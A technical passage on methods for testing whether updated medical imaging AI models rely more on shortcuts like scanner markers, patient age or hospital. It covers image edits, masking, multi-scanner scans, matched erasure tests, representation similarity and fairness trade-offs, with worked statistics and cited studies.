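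When a model performs worse at another site, the classification threshold can be part of the cause. On DeepDRiD, the fine-tuned RETFound had a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 0.8%, so it classified nearly every eye as diseased. Its AUC was also poor, so no threshold would have helped much. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure for glaucoma, with a specificity of 8.1%, but the AUC was still 0.816, so a different threshold could have restored a reasonable balance between sensitivity and specificity.

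Other comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned models also have mixed results. Phuntsho and colleagues describe one on brain tumours in which frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of the pathology model UNI performed about equally well on local tissue, but the frozen version did better on an outside collection. For swelling at the centre of the retina, *Evaluating Fundus-Specific Foundation Models for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2025) found that classifiers trained on a frozen RETFound did far worse than fully fine-tuned versions, whichever dataset they were trained on. In *VOLMO* (2026), neither a frozen nor an unfrozen RETFound was better for every eye condition.

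These results fit Phuntsho and colleagues' broader finding that no method is consistently best, so the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much testing an update needs.

### Fine-tuning that makes a model less sensitive to the scanner

The goal of training may matter more than the number of parameters it changes. Filiot and colleagues raised the PathoROB index of ten pathology models by training them specifically to be less sensitive to scanner and stain. Their paper doesn't state how many parameters they trained, so it isn't evidence for full fine-tuning in particular.

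*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar results with LoRA, which trained less than 5% of the parameters. The method, SPECTRA, uses images of the same tissue under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. In each step, the model has to match a patch from one combination of scanner and stain to the same spot under another. All the candidate patches share one scanner and one stain, so recognising either doesn't help the model find the match. The index rose for all seven models. Five of them were also in Filiot and colleagues' study, and their final scores differ by at most 0.03 between the two studies. SPECTRA's scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training.

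The fine-tuned models did worse on one set of tasks, classifying images from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. Their accuracy scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. Each source code in TCGA stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a model that recognises the source has a clue to the diagnosis. The models could have stopped using this shortcut or lost useful information, and the experiments don't show which. In the invented example, a version that stopped using the marker would be better, even though its AUC on the original patients would drop from 0.90 to 0.80. A small loss of accuracy after an update may therefore be a good sign, but confirming this requires testing what the model relies on.

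PathoROB measures what a model encodes. Very few studies measure reliance on a named shortcut in a clinical model before and after fine-tuning.

Fel and colleagues, who work at the AI company Goodfire, provide evidence that training can reduce reliance. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

task error + λ × average of ν²

Here ν measures how much the score responds when the cue changes inside the representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The cue can stay in the representation as long as it doesn't affect the score. The method was tested on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, with an irrelevant cue tied to the label. Accuracy for the patient group where the model was least accurate rose to what was considered the highest attainable level. The experiment didn't follow a marketed device through a routine update, so it doesn't show how often such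 updates change what a model relies on.

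## Testing reliance by changing the cue in the image

The most direct way to find out whether an update has made a model rely more on a cue is to change only that cue in a set of images and compare how the two versions respond. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a fixed set of images that neither version has trained on, with diagnoses that don't come from the model.
2. Copy each image, and add, remove or swap one cue from the list in the copy.
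3. Make a control copy with an edit of the same size that doesn't involve the cue.
4. Run both versions on the originals and the copies, at the threshold the hospital uses.
5. Record how far each score moved and which answers changed, then compare the versions image by image.

The tester should decide how large a difference is acceptable before running either version, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a result after seeing it.

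### A marker added to 400 images

Suppose a hospital takes 400 X-rays of healthy patients and pastes an "ICU" marker into a copy of each. The marker changes the answer from negative to positive on 8 images with the old version of the model and on 32 with the new one. Four images change with both versions. No answers change from positive to negative.

| | New version becomes positive | New version doesn't change |
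|---|---|---|
| Old version becomes positive | 4 | 4 |
| Old version doesn't change | 28 | 364 |

The rates are 2% and 8%, a difference of 6 percentage points. Both versions saw the same images, so the calculation depends on the 32 images where they responded differently:

difference = (28 − 4)/400 = 0.06

standard error = √(28 + 4 − (28 − 4)²/400)/400 ≈ 0.0138

The 95% interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.0138, or about 3.3 to 8.7 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as coming from different patients would give a slightly wider interval, 3.0 to 9.0.

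If the hospital had set a limit of 2 points, the new version would fail, because the lower end of the interval is above 2. It would pass with a limit of 10. With a limit of 5, the result would be undecided and the hospital would need more images. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't count as a pass, since a small test can easily miss a large effect. For example, if the versions responded differently on 32 images, half in each direction, the interval would be 0 ± 2.8 points. That is too wide to pass a 2-point limit, so the hospital would need about 770 images.

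Counting changed answers can miss large shifts in the score. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.10 to 0.40 doesn't count, but a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 does. *Look at What Matters* (2026), which inserts markers into eye photographs, therefore reports both the average change in predicted probability and the share of images whose disease grade changed. Tests on healthy images reveal only false positives. To find out whether the new version would miss more disease when the marker is absent, the hospital has to erase the marker from images of patients with pneumonia and count the positive answers that turn negative.

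### Checking that the test can find a shortcut

A test that finds no reliance on a cue may be insensitive. One way to check is to run it on a model deliberately trained to use the cue. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, added a green dot to 90% of the melanomas in a set of skin images and to 5% of the other lesions, then trained a classifier on them. When they moved the dot to the other lesions in the test images, accuracy averaged over the classes fell by 25.1 points. With a smaller dot, on 80% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, it fell by 11.5 points. A model trained without the dot scored about the same in both conditions.

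*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how often an artificial microscope lens appeared in the skin images used to train ten models. A manufacturer could do the same with its own scanner's marker to find out how strong a model's reliance on the marker must be before the test detects it.

Editing can also provide evidence that a model does not rely on a suspected cue. Huang and colleagues found that the AUC of their chest X-ray model was 0.046 higher when the rotation of the film favoured the correct diagnosis than when it favoured the wrong one, just below the limit of 0.05 they had set before seeing any results. Rotation leaves black corners, so they filled the corners in. The difference hardly changed (0.051), which suggests that the model was responding to something other than the corners.

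### Traces left by the edit

Editing software can add new cues to an image. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists blur, seams, inconsistent texture and missing anatomy, and recommends that experts review edited images and delete the faulty ones. If a model responds to a seam around an erased marker, the tester may wrongly conclude that it relied on the marker.

The best safeguard is a control edit. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used one to test models that answer questions about an image, such as whether it shows a polyp. They erased the lesion by filling the area with plausible tissue, and made a control image by filling an area of the same shape elsewhere. Their measure is

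gap = share of erased images answered "absent" − share of control images answered "absent"

where "absent" includes cases that the model refers to a doctor. The gap is zero for a model that always gives the same answer, and also for one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit.

The same subtraction works for a marker. If a blank patch the size of the "ICU" marker turned 7 of the 400 images positive in the old version and 30 in the new one, the new version would have become more sensitive to patches in general, and the letters would account for almost none of the 6-point difference.

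Gurram and colleagues also tried edits that removed only part of the lesion or none of it. They tested these edits on 143 lesions, using a model they were developing, at an early stage of its training.

| Edit | Lesions answered "absent" or referred |
|---|---|
| Fill an area away from the lesion | 4.2% |
| Fill a ring around the lesion | 7.7% |
| Erase the lesion, then paste it back | 7.0% |
| Erase half of the lesion | 19.6% |
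| Erase all of it | 86.7% |

The answers therefore depended mostly on how much of the lesion remained. The editing still left traces. A classifier trained to detect edits could separate control images from untouched ones with an AUC of 0.826. Two specialists did much worse (0.64 and 0.68), so a model may detect an edit even after a person has approved it.

An edit can also fail to remove what it should. Nine commercial models recognised 83–89% of the lesions but still reported the finding in 41–62% of the images edited to erase it. Some of those answers may have been right, because when the specialists read 36 of the edited images, they still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the commercial models reported it 43% of the time. This is better evidence that they were responding to something other than the lesion, but it comes from few images and only one specialist per type of image.

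The finished model, MedScope-4B, is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, so the study also compares the two versions. The original reported 42.0% of the erased lesions and the fine-tuned version only 9.6%, while the gap rose from 0.338 to 0.758. The researchers then tested both versions on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each pair from the same video, with a polyp in only one frame. Both versions had a gap of 0.243. The fine-tuning data had included edited images, and the improvement on edited images did not carry over to the unedited frames. A manufacturer should keep its test edits out of the fine-tuning data and confirm the result on unedited pairs where available. It also still needs to run the ordinary accuracy test, because MedScope-4B missed the pneumothorax in all 100 affected X-rays of one test set.

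### Hiding the diseased region

Researchers can hide the diseased region to test what a model relies on, without having to name a cue first. The chest X-ray part of *Mask of Truth* used 93,203 images from Spain and hid the lungs with either a mask that followed their outline or a rectangle, which also removed their shape.

A model trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.86 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) when a mask following the outline of the lungs hid them, and 0.47 when only the lungs were visible. Because the fluid lies around the lungs, the mask may have left it visible in the first case and cut it off in the second. The difference therefore may not mean that the model ignored the lungs.

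In a stricter test, models trained and tested on images with a rectangle over the lungs still had AUCs of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident who read images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart, which the outline mask doesn't cover. The image outside the rectangle clearly contains information that predicts the diagnosis. Because the researchers trained these models on masked images, the result doesn't prove that a model trained on whole images would use that information.

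The researchers also expected shortcuts learned from one dataset to fail on another. On X-rays from the NIH, the models trained on images without the lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63, but those trained on the lungs alone did little better (0.51 to 0.67). Poor results at another hospital are therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a shortcut.

A mask can also become a cue. In eye photographs, the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the optic disc for only one group, either the glaucoma patients or the healthy people. The AUC of a model trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0. Masks that follow the anatomy can reveal the diagnosis through their size, so testers should use the same mask size for everyone.

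The tester compares the old and new versions by running both on the same masked images. If the AUC were 0.55 for the old version and 0.70 for the new one, the new version would be getting more information from outside the lungs. The tester would still have to find out which cue the new version was using, and whether the black rectangle affected the two versions differently.

### Scanning the same specimen on several scanners

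In pathology, a tester can scan the same glass slide on several machines, which changes the scanner but not the tissue. Any difference in the model's output then comes from the scanning. Repeating an X-ray would expose the patient to more radiation, but a clinic could photograph an eye or a mole with two cameras.

*SCORPION* (2025) shows how to build such a test set. It scanned each of 48 slides on five scanners, aligned the scans with software, and cut out ten matching regions per slide. This produced 480 regions, each with five images of the same tissue.

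Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six scanners. Their models predict whether a tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of drug. For each specimen, they compared the models' raw outputs, before conversion to a probability, using the coefficient of variation:

CoV = (standard deviation across scanners) / |mean across scanners|

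They averaged this over 224 test specimens. A CoV of zero would mean that the scanner made no difference.

The researchers kept five foundation models frozen and trained new final layers for each, once with ordinary training and once with a method called ScanGen. ScanGen adds a training penalty that makes representations of the same specimen from different scanners more similar, and representations of different specimens from the same scanner less similar.

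| Foundation model | CoV, ordinary | CoV, ScanGen | AUC, ordinary | AUC, ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

The AUC was a poor indicator of sensitivity to the scanner. Virchow's AUC rose by only 0.014 while its CoV fell by more than half. GigaPath's AUC rose more, but its CoV fell by only 8%. GigaPath's outputs also varied more between two magnifications after ScanGen training (0.193, up from 0.174), so an update that reduces reliance on one cue can increase sensitivity to another.

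The CoV becomes very large when the mean output is close to zero. Outputs of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 have a CoV of 0.05, while outputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are equally far apart but have a CoV of 0.5. So a few borderline specimens can dominate the average. A tester should also report how often the final answer depends on the scanner.

*Deep learning predicts EGFR mutation status from histology images* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2025) has a test set of 2,261 scans, the same number as Carloni and colleagues'. The predictions agreed in 90.4% of cases across five of six scanners, according to the summary in Larvol's *Lunit SCOPE Genotype Predictor*. This figure excludes the sixth scanner, and a hospital that owns one would want to know the agreement rate with it included.

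For tests with several grades, the size of the disagreement matters too. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the cancer grades that the same slides received on three scanners. Agreement was 0.905 to 0.956, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and larger disagreements lower the score more. Most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most of the others differed by one grade.

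### Generated X-rays

Image generators can make changes that would be hard to make by hand. *RoentMod* takes a real chest X-ray and a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and produces an X-ray of the same patient with that disease added. Its developers combined two existing generators without further training. The program adds diseases rather than scanner markers, so it tests whether a model uses one disease as a shortcut for another.

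To check the edits, the developers took 100 X-rays with no recorded disease and generated eight versions of each, with different findings. A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist each read 400 of the 800 images without seeing the prompts, and they judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89–99% of the images meant to show them, but emphysema appeared in only 76% and lung nodules in 70%, so the developers dropped those two. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which may have inflated the realism figure.

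The developers then ran four chest X-ray models on images before and after adding a disease. All four gave higher scores for diseases that the developers had not asked the generator to add. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass moved the image up by 20 to 58 percentile points when all the patients were ranked by their scores for each of the other diseases.

Part of this increase may be correct, because the generator often changed more than it should. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added fluid in the lungs and in 35–50% of those with other added diseases, so a model that reports an enlarged heart in these images may be right. The developers used the readers' findings as a reference but acknowledge that the generator could also have made changes too subtle for a person to see.

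Image generators learn from images in which diseases and treatments occur together, and can reproduce that association. *RadEdit* (2024) identifies this problem and uses masks to restrict which parts of an X-ray may change. Without a mask, a generator told to remove a chest drain might also remove the pneumothorax, and a fall in the clinical model's score would then not be evidence that the model relies on the drain.

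Masks don't help when the cue affects the whole image, such as the direction of the X-ray beam. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, check their edited images in three ways. They run the generator without requesting a change, which should return the same image. They make a change and reverse it, which should restore the original. They also use separate classifiers to see whether the requested property changed and the others stayed the same. After they changed the beam direction, the classifiers detected the new direction in 99.6% of images but classified pleural effusion correctly in only 72.6%. Errors by the effusion classifier could explain some of that shortfall, but a tester using these images would need to rule out that the edit had also altered the disease shown.

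### What a passed test leaves open

If the whole interval is below the limit, the tester can rule out a large increase in reliance on this cue, but only for the form and threshold tested. A model version that ignores the letters "ICU" may still respond to "PORTABLE", and results from adults may not apply to children. Cues missing from the list remain untested unless masking happens to expose them.

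Changing one cue at a time can miss cues that act together. Suppose the new version raises its score if it detects either the "ICU" marker or the texture of the portable scanner. Erasing the marker from a portable X-ray would not change the score, because the texture would still be there. If the version instead raised its score only when both were present, pasting the marker into an X-ray from the ordinary machine would not change the score. Changing both cues at once would reveal either pattern, but ten cues make 45 pairs, so the tester has to choose which to test. It is sensible to start with the pairs that occur together most often in the fine-tuning data.

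Anyone who can submit images to both versions can run these tests, without access to the parameters or representations. Gurram and colleagues tested the nine commercial models through their providers' ordinary interfaces. A hospital can do the same if its device accepts edited images, although a device that returns only "positive" or "negative" won't show score changes too small to change the result. The hospital should run the original and edited images through the old version before the update and save the results. If the supplier replaces the old version first, the hospital can still measure how the new one responds to the marker, but not whether the update changed that response.

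## Testing reliance on age, sex or hospital, which cannot be edited out

No simple edit changes a patient's age, but someone with access to a model's representations can remove the information about age and measure how much worse the model becomes at detecting the disease. Someone who has only the model's scores can compare them between patients who have the same diagnosis but differ in age.

### Two explanations for the same drop

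Suppose removing age from a glaucoma model's representations lowers its AUC from 0.85 to 0.80. The model may have used age as a shortcut, which would make a false alarm more likely for a healthy 75-year-old. But because glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, removing age may also have removed some of the evidence of glaucoma, which would lower the AUC even if the model had not used age as a shortcut. Sharma calls this an overlap.

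Comparing glaucoma patients with healthy people of the same age should show whether the model used age only as a shortcut or whether the signs of age and glaucoma overlap in the images. Age can't help a model tell these two groups apart, so if it was only a shortcut, removing age information should not reduce the AUC. If the signs overlap, removing it should still reduce the AUC, because some information about glaucoma would be lost too.

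### The matched erasure test

Sharma's test begins by finding the direction in the representation that corresponds to age. If h is the list of features for an image, then

age direction = average h of patients aged 60 or over − average h of younger patients

The tester finds a sex direction in the same way, then adjusts the two so that they have length 1 and are at right angles. Call the results a and s. The next step subtracts the part of each representation that lies along them:

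h′ = h − (h·a)a − (h·s)s

Here h·a is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and measures how far the image lies along the age direction. The tester trains one simple classifier (a logistic regression) on h and another on h′, and compares them on patients that neither has seen:

cost = AUC after removal − AUC before removal

A negative cost means that removal did harm.

The tester then pairs each diseased patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, and repeats the procedure on these pairs alone. Removing any two directions can lower the AUC a little. To measure this effect, the tester shuffles the ages and sexes among the patients 20 times, builds directions from the shuffled data and removes those instead:

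excess cost = cost on matched patients − average cost with shuffled ages and sexes

One pairing could give a misleading result by chance, so the test averages the excess over 20 random pairings. The excess should be near zero for a shortcut and negative for an overlap.

Sharma applied the test to 12 combinations of model and disease, and removing age and sex lowered the AUC in all of them. On PAPILA, a set of 420 eye photographs, the AUC fell by between 0.032 and 0.090, but the drop was no longer detectable after matching 79 pairs on age. On ODIR-5K, which has 6,713 photographs, matching on age alone left an excess of −0.008 for the retinal model RETFound. Matching on sex as well brought the excess to −0.0003. Leaving one patient characteristic out of the matching can therefore make a shortcut look like a biological overlap.

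### Checks with known answers

To check that the test could detect a real overlap, Sharma created an artificial one by shifting the representations of diseased patients along the age direction, as if the disease made them look older. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the excess was −0.024 for enlarged hearts on chest X-rays but only −0.007 for glaucoma on ODIR-5K. The classifier had rebuilt much of the erased signal from other features, so the test can miss moderate overlaps.

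The test can also report overlaps that don't exist. When Sharma invented a disease label that depended partly on true age, one of two models showed a false overlap in three of six trials, with an excess of up to −0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the smallest effect the test can resolve.

Another check made the healthy group younger, which widened the age gap between the groups from 5.3 to 9.3 years. RETFound's performance drop on all patients nearly doubled, from −0.030 to −0.058, but the excess drop after matching hardly changed (−0.006 and −0.005). Matching had removed the added link between age and diagnosis, as intended.

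There is a third explanation that these checks don't rule out. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, removed information about chest tubes from representations of 19,237 X-rays. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. If the effects of the tube and the disease simply add up, the difference between the average image with a tube and the average image without one is

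effect of a tube + (0.88 − 0.11) × effect of a pneumothorax

so removing the "tube" direction also removes part of the disease. The AUC of a simple classifier for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Even among images without tubes, where tubes couldn't have helped, it fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

The same could happen with age on PAPILA, where the glaucoma patients are older than the healthy people. Removing the age direction would lower the AUC even if the classifier did not use age, and the drop would disappear after matching, as it does when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Evidence that the PAPILA classifiers use age therefore has to come from their scores.

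### Fine-tuning on PAPILA and ODIR-5K

Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks along with a new prediction layer, three times on each dataset with a different random seed each time. The table compares these versions with a simple classifier on the frozen model.

| | AUC | Correlation of score with age, eyes without glaucoma | Drop in AUC after matching on age |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, frozen | 0.826 | 0.259 | 0.042 |
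| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827–0.837 | 0.465–0.499 | 0.097–0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, frozen | 0.827 | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910–0.912 | 0.145–0.152 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning made the scores much more dependent on age, but an accuracy test would not have detected a problem. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved the AUC considerably, and the scores' correlation with age rose only slightly. The improvement held when the patients were matched on age, so age can't explain it.

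On PAPILA, the increase showed up only in the scores. The erasure cost was about −0.04 in all three fine-tuned versions and −0.044 in the frozen model when measured at the same layer, so it would not have revealed the change.

The comparison is weakened because the frozen scores came from features two-thirds of the way through the network and the fine-tuned scores came from its end. A classifier on the frozen model's last layer had an AUC of 0.860 on PAPILA, so the choice of layer may account for some of the difference between the versions. The datasets also differ in size and in how strongly age predicts glaucoma, so the experiment can't show which of these made the shortcut grow. With 79 pairs, PAPILA was too small to match on sex as well.

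An ophthalmologist who didn't know the ages or scores also reviewed 20 healthy PAPILA eyes, the ten with the highest scores from the frozen model and the ten with the lowest. The people with high-scoring eyes were 15 years older on average, but the cup-to-disc ratio, a standard sign of glaucoma, was about the same in both groups (0.35 and 0.37). However, the ophthalmologist rated image quality as fair or poor in five of eight high-scoring eyes and in none of nine low-scoring ones. The model may have been responding to blurred photographs, which could be more common in older patients.

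### Two statistics that need only scores

The last two columns of the table don't require access to the model's representations. The first is Spearman's rank correlation between score and age among patients without the disease. The hospital ranks these patients by score and by age, and if there are no ties calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a patient's two ranks and n is the number of patients. All of these patients are healthy, so the link between age and the disease can't explain a high correlation.

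The second statistic is

D = AUC on all patients − AUC on age-matched patients

and estimates how much of the AUC comes from age differences between diseased and healthy patients.

A hospital compares two versions by running both on the same patients, whose diagnoses are confirmed and ages recorded, and using the same matched pairs. Suppose both versions have an AUC of 0.84 on all patients, but on matched patients the old version's AUC is 0.81 and the new version's is 0.74. D, the AUC on all patients minus the AUC on matched patients, has risen from 0.03 to 0.10.

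The hospital can get an interval for the change by resampling its patients with replacement about 1,000 times, keeping each patient's two scores together, and recalculating both statistics each time. Sharma's intervals suggest that a few hundred images can reveal a large change but not a small one. For one fine-tuned version, the interval for the rise in correlation was 0.118 to 0.308 with PAPILA's 420 eyes and 0.009 to 0.071 with ODIR-5K's 6,713. If the device returns only "positive" or "negative", the hospital can instead compare false-positive rates in older and younger healthy patients.

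Neither statistic shows why the scores depend on age. Some of the older patients recorded as healthy may have undiagnosed early disease, and a more sensitive version would correctly give them higher scores. Matching leaves out many of the young healthy patients who are easy to classify, so D can also be large because the disease is harder to recognise in older eyes. A rise in either statistic is a reason for clinicians to look at the patients whose scores changed most.

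A more formal option is the partial confounder test from Spisak (2022), *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*. Its null hypothesis is that the predictions are independent of the suspected variable among patients with the same true diagnosis. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* uses it alongside a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the variable entirely drives the predictions. A low p-value in the partial test is therefore evidence that the predictions depend on the variable, while a low p-value in the full test is evidence that they don't depend on it alone. But a p-value doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. With enough patients, both versions of the model could get low p-values in the partial test even if one depended on age far more than the other, so the hospital would still need the change in ρ or D.

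### Matching on scanner and hospital

The same calculation works for a scanner if the hospital compares diseased and healthy patients imaged on the same machine. Take the two X-ray machines from the first section, where 200 of 500 intensive-care images and 50 of 500 others showed pneumonia. If someone picks a diseased and a healthy patient at random, both come from the same machine 44% of the time. In 48% of pairs the diseased patient comes from intensive care and the healthy one doesn't, and in 8% it is the other way round. A model that relied only on the "ICU" marker would have an AUC of

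0.44 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.70

on all patients, but only 0.5 on patients from the same machine. D would be 0.20.

A tester with access to the representations can also run the erasure test with a scanner direction instead of the age direction. Sharma didn't match on scanner or hospital, so the known-answer checks don't cover this use.

Matching fails when the cue always occurs with the same clinical circumstances. If a scanner is used only in intensive care, its patients are also sicker, more often lying down and more likely to have tubes. A model's AUC may fall when the tester compares only patients imaged on that scanner, but the tester can't tell whether the model had relied on the scanner or on these other differences. Statistical adjustment can't separate them, because the data contain no intensive-care patients from another machine and no outpatients from this one. The hospital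 would have to collect such images, for example by moving the scanner to another department for a few weeks.

There may also be too few patients to match. In He and colleagues' data, only 170 of about 16,000 images without a pneumothorax showed a chest tube. Matching on more variables leaves even fewer patients, though it can be informative when there are enough data, as in Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture study. Matching on the scanner still leaves other differences between hospitals, such as the tissue processing and image storage that *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) lists for pathology.

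### Training models to encode age more or less strongly

An older method, ShorT, changes the training instead of the finished model. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, gave a chest X-ray model a second task, predicting the patient's age. They strengthened or reversed the training signal from this task to make the model encode age more or less strongly, and trained 125 versions this way. Age was acting as a shortcut if the versions that encoded it more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

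For pleural effusion, the correlation between the error in predicting age and the unevenness of the disease model's error rates was −0.224. The sign is negative because a smaller error in predicting age means that age is more strongly encoded. When the researchers selected training data in which patients with effusion were about 11 years older than the others, the correlation strengthened to −0.668. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer significant (0.116).

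Again, how strongly a model encoded age was by itself a poor guide to how much its error rates varied with age. Among versions that encoded age about equally well, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% after training on biased data. In the data for a separate skin model, acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the others. That model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on the difference in missed cases, so something else probably caused it.

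ShorT is mainly useful to manufacturers, because it requires retraining the model many times. It tests a training method and dataset, not the version a hospital receives. Brown and colleagues also note that it detects a shortcut without measuring its size.

### Removing the hospital from pathology features

A similar reversal of the training signal can remove information permanently. Zhang and Luber (2025), in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, kept the pathology model UNI frozen and trained a small network to transform its features. One classifier tried to predict the type of breast cancer from the transformed features, and another tried to predict the hospital. The small network's training minimised

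disease error − λ × hospital error

where λ sets how strongly it tries to hide the hospital. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, and the AUC for the type of cancer fell from 0.982 to 0.961. Another method, which aligned the features from different hospitals, hid the hospital completely but also reduced the AUC for cancer type to 0.470, no better than chance.

The small loss with the first method is encouraging, but the task was easy because the researchers kept only patches that another model had already classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The figures also come from the four hospitals used in training, so they don't show that the transformed features work better at a new hospital.

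### Whether the information should be removed

Removing demographic information can make a model fairer. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, removed age, sex and race from the chest X-ray representations of BiomedCLIP, a medical foundation model. They used LEACE, a method that prevents any linear classifier from recovering the removed information in the data used to fit LEACE. Before removal, the model wrongly classified ill patients as healthy more often in people under 40 than in the largest age group, by 16.7 percentage points. Removal reduced this gap to 5.4 points and lowered AUC by about 0.02. But in people aged 80 and over, the model went from missing disease 2.7 points less often than in the largest group to missing it 3.5 points more often.

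Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that removing all demographic information is the wrong goal. If the representations have the same distribution in men and women, a model must call the same share of each group positive. Suppose a disease affects 30% of men and 10% of women. A model that calls 20% of each group positive makes errors in at least 10% of men and 10% of women, and for any other share the two error rates still add up to at least 20 percentage points:

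error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |disease rate in group 1 − disease rate in group 2|

Their alternative removes the information separately among diseased and healthy patients, so the groups can keep different disease rates. To make disease rates differ more between the sexes, they dropped half of the women with fluid in the lungs from the CheXpert data. The difference in error rates between men and women was 0.10 with ordinary training, 0.05 after removing the information across all patients and 0.02 after removing it separately by diagnosis. Both methods lowered the AUC by only 0.01, but they made the predicted probabilities less accurate for one sex relative to the other.

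Removal across all patients did not do much harm there, perhaps because it was incomplete, as a classifier could still recover the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.62. On a non-medical dataset where removal was nearly complete (AUC 0.52), the AUC for the main task fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the difference in error rates grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their methods had also left information behind. Askari and Golnari's results fit this explanation, since a small neural network could still recover sex from BiomedCLIP's representations with an AUC of 0.79. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both are compatible with reducing excess demographic information, and Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping as much as accurate and fair prediction requires.

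Removing group information within each diagnosis forces the groups to look alike, which can hide real differences in severity. For example, patients in one group may have more severe disease because they tend to be diagnosed later.

The same inequality applies to removing a hospital's identity, even though, unlike a patient's age, it isn't a sign of disease. In Zech and colleagues' data, the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH differed by 33 percentage points, so removing every trace of the hospital across all patients would force the error rates at the two hospitals to add up to at least 33%. Removing it separately within each diagnosis avoids this, but requires enough diseased and healthy patients from every hospital.

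## Comparing the two versions' internal features and explanations

A manufacturer with access to both versions of a model can compare what they compute internally. It runs both on a fixed reference set of cases that neither version has trained on, and saves each image's representation at every layer. It can also compare explanations, such as heat maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. Some of these comparisons take little work because they need neither diagnoses nor edited images. However, features and explanations can change without any change in the model's reliance on a cue, and vice versa.

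### Measuring drift with a single number

The features of two versions may not match one to one, because an update can shuffle them or spread one feature over several. The usual solution is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the two versions represent the same pairs of images as similar. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing networks.

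Let X be a table of the old version's features, with a row for each image and a column for each feature, and let Y be the same table for the new version. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the product of one feature from the new version and one from the old, summed over all images. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 1 means the representations are identical apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale.

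Take four X-rays, showing a cloudy or a clear lung, with or without the "ICU" marker. The old version has a feature o, which is 1 for a cloudy lung and −1 for a clear one, and a feature m, which is 1 with the marker and −1 without it. The new version triples m and leaves o alone. Then

‖YᵀX‖² = 4² + 12² = 160

‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖ = √(4² + 4²) × √(4² + 36²) ≈ 204.9

so CKA is about 0.78. If the last layer gives m a weight of zero in both versions, every score is the same as before and the drift is harmless. If the update instead leaves both features alone and raises the weight on m from 0 to 1, CKA stays at exactly 1, although the model has started to rely on the marker as much as on the lung. A manufacturer that retrains only the last layer therefore learns nothing from CKA.

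CKA can also miss a change in the features themselves. Suppose the old version represents only the cloudiness of the lung, and the update adds a marker feature a tenth as large. CKA would be 0.99995, but a large weight on the new feature could make the model's score depend heavily on the marker. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which CKA barely changed when researchers removed the parts of a representation that varied least, although simple classifiers became much less accurate without them.

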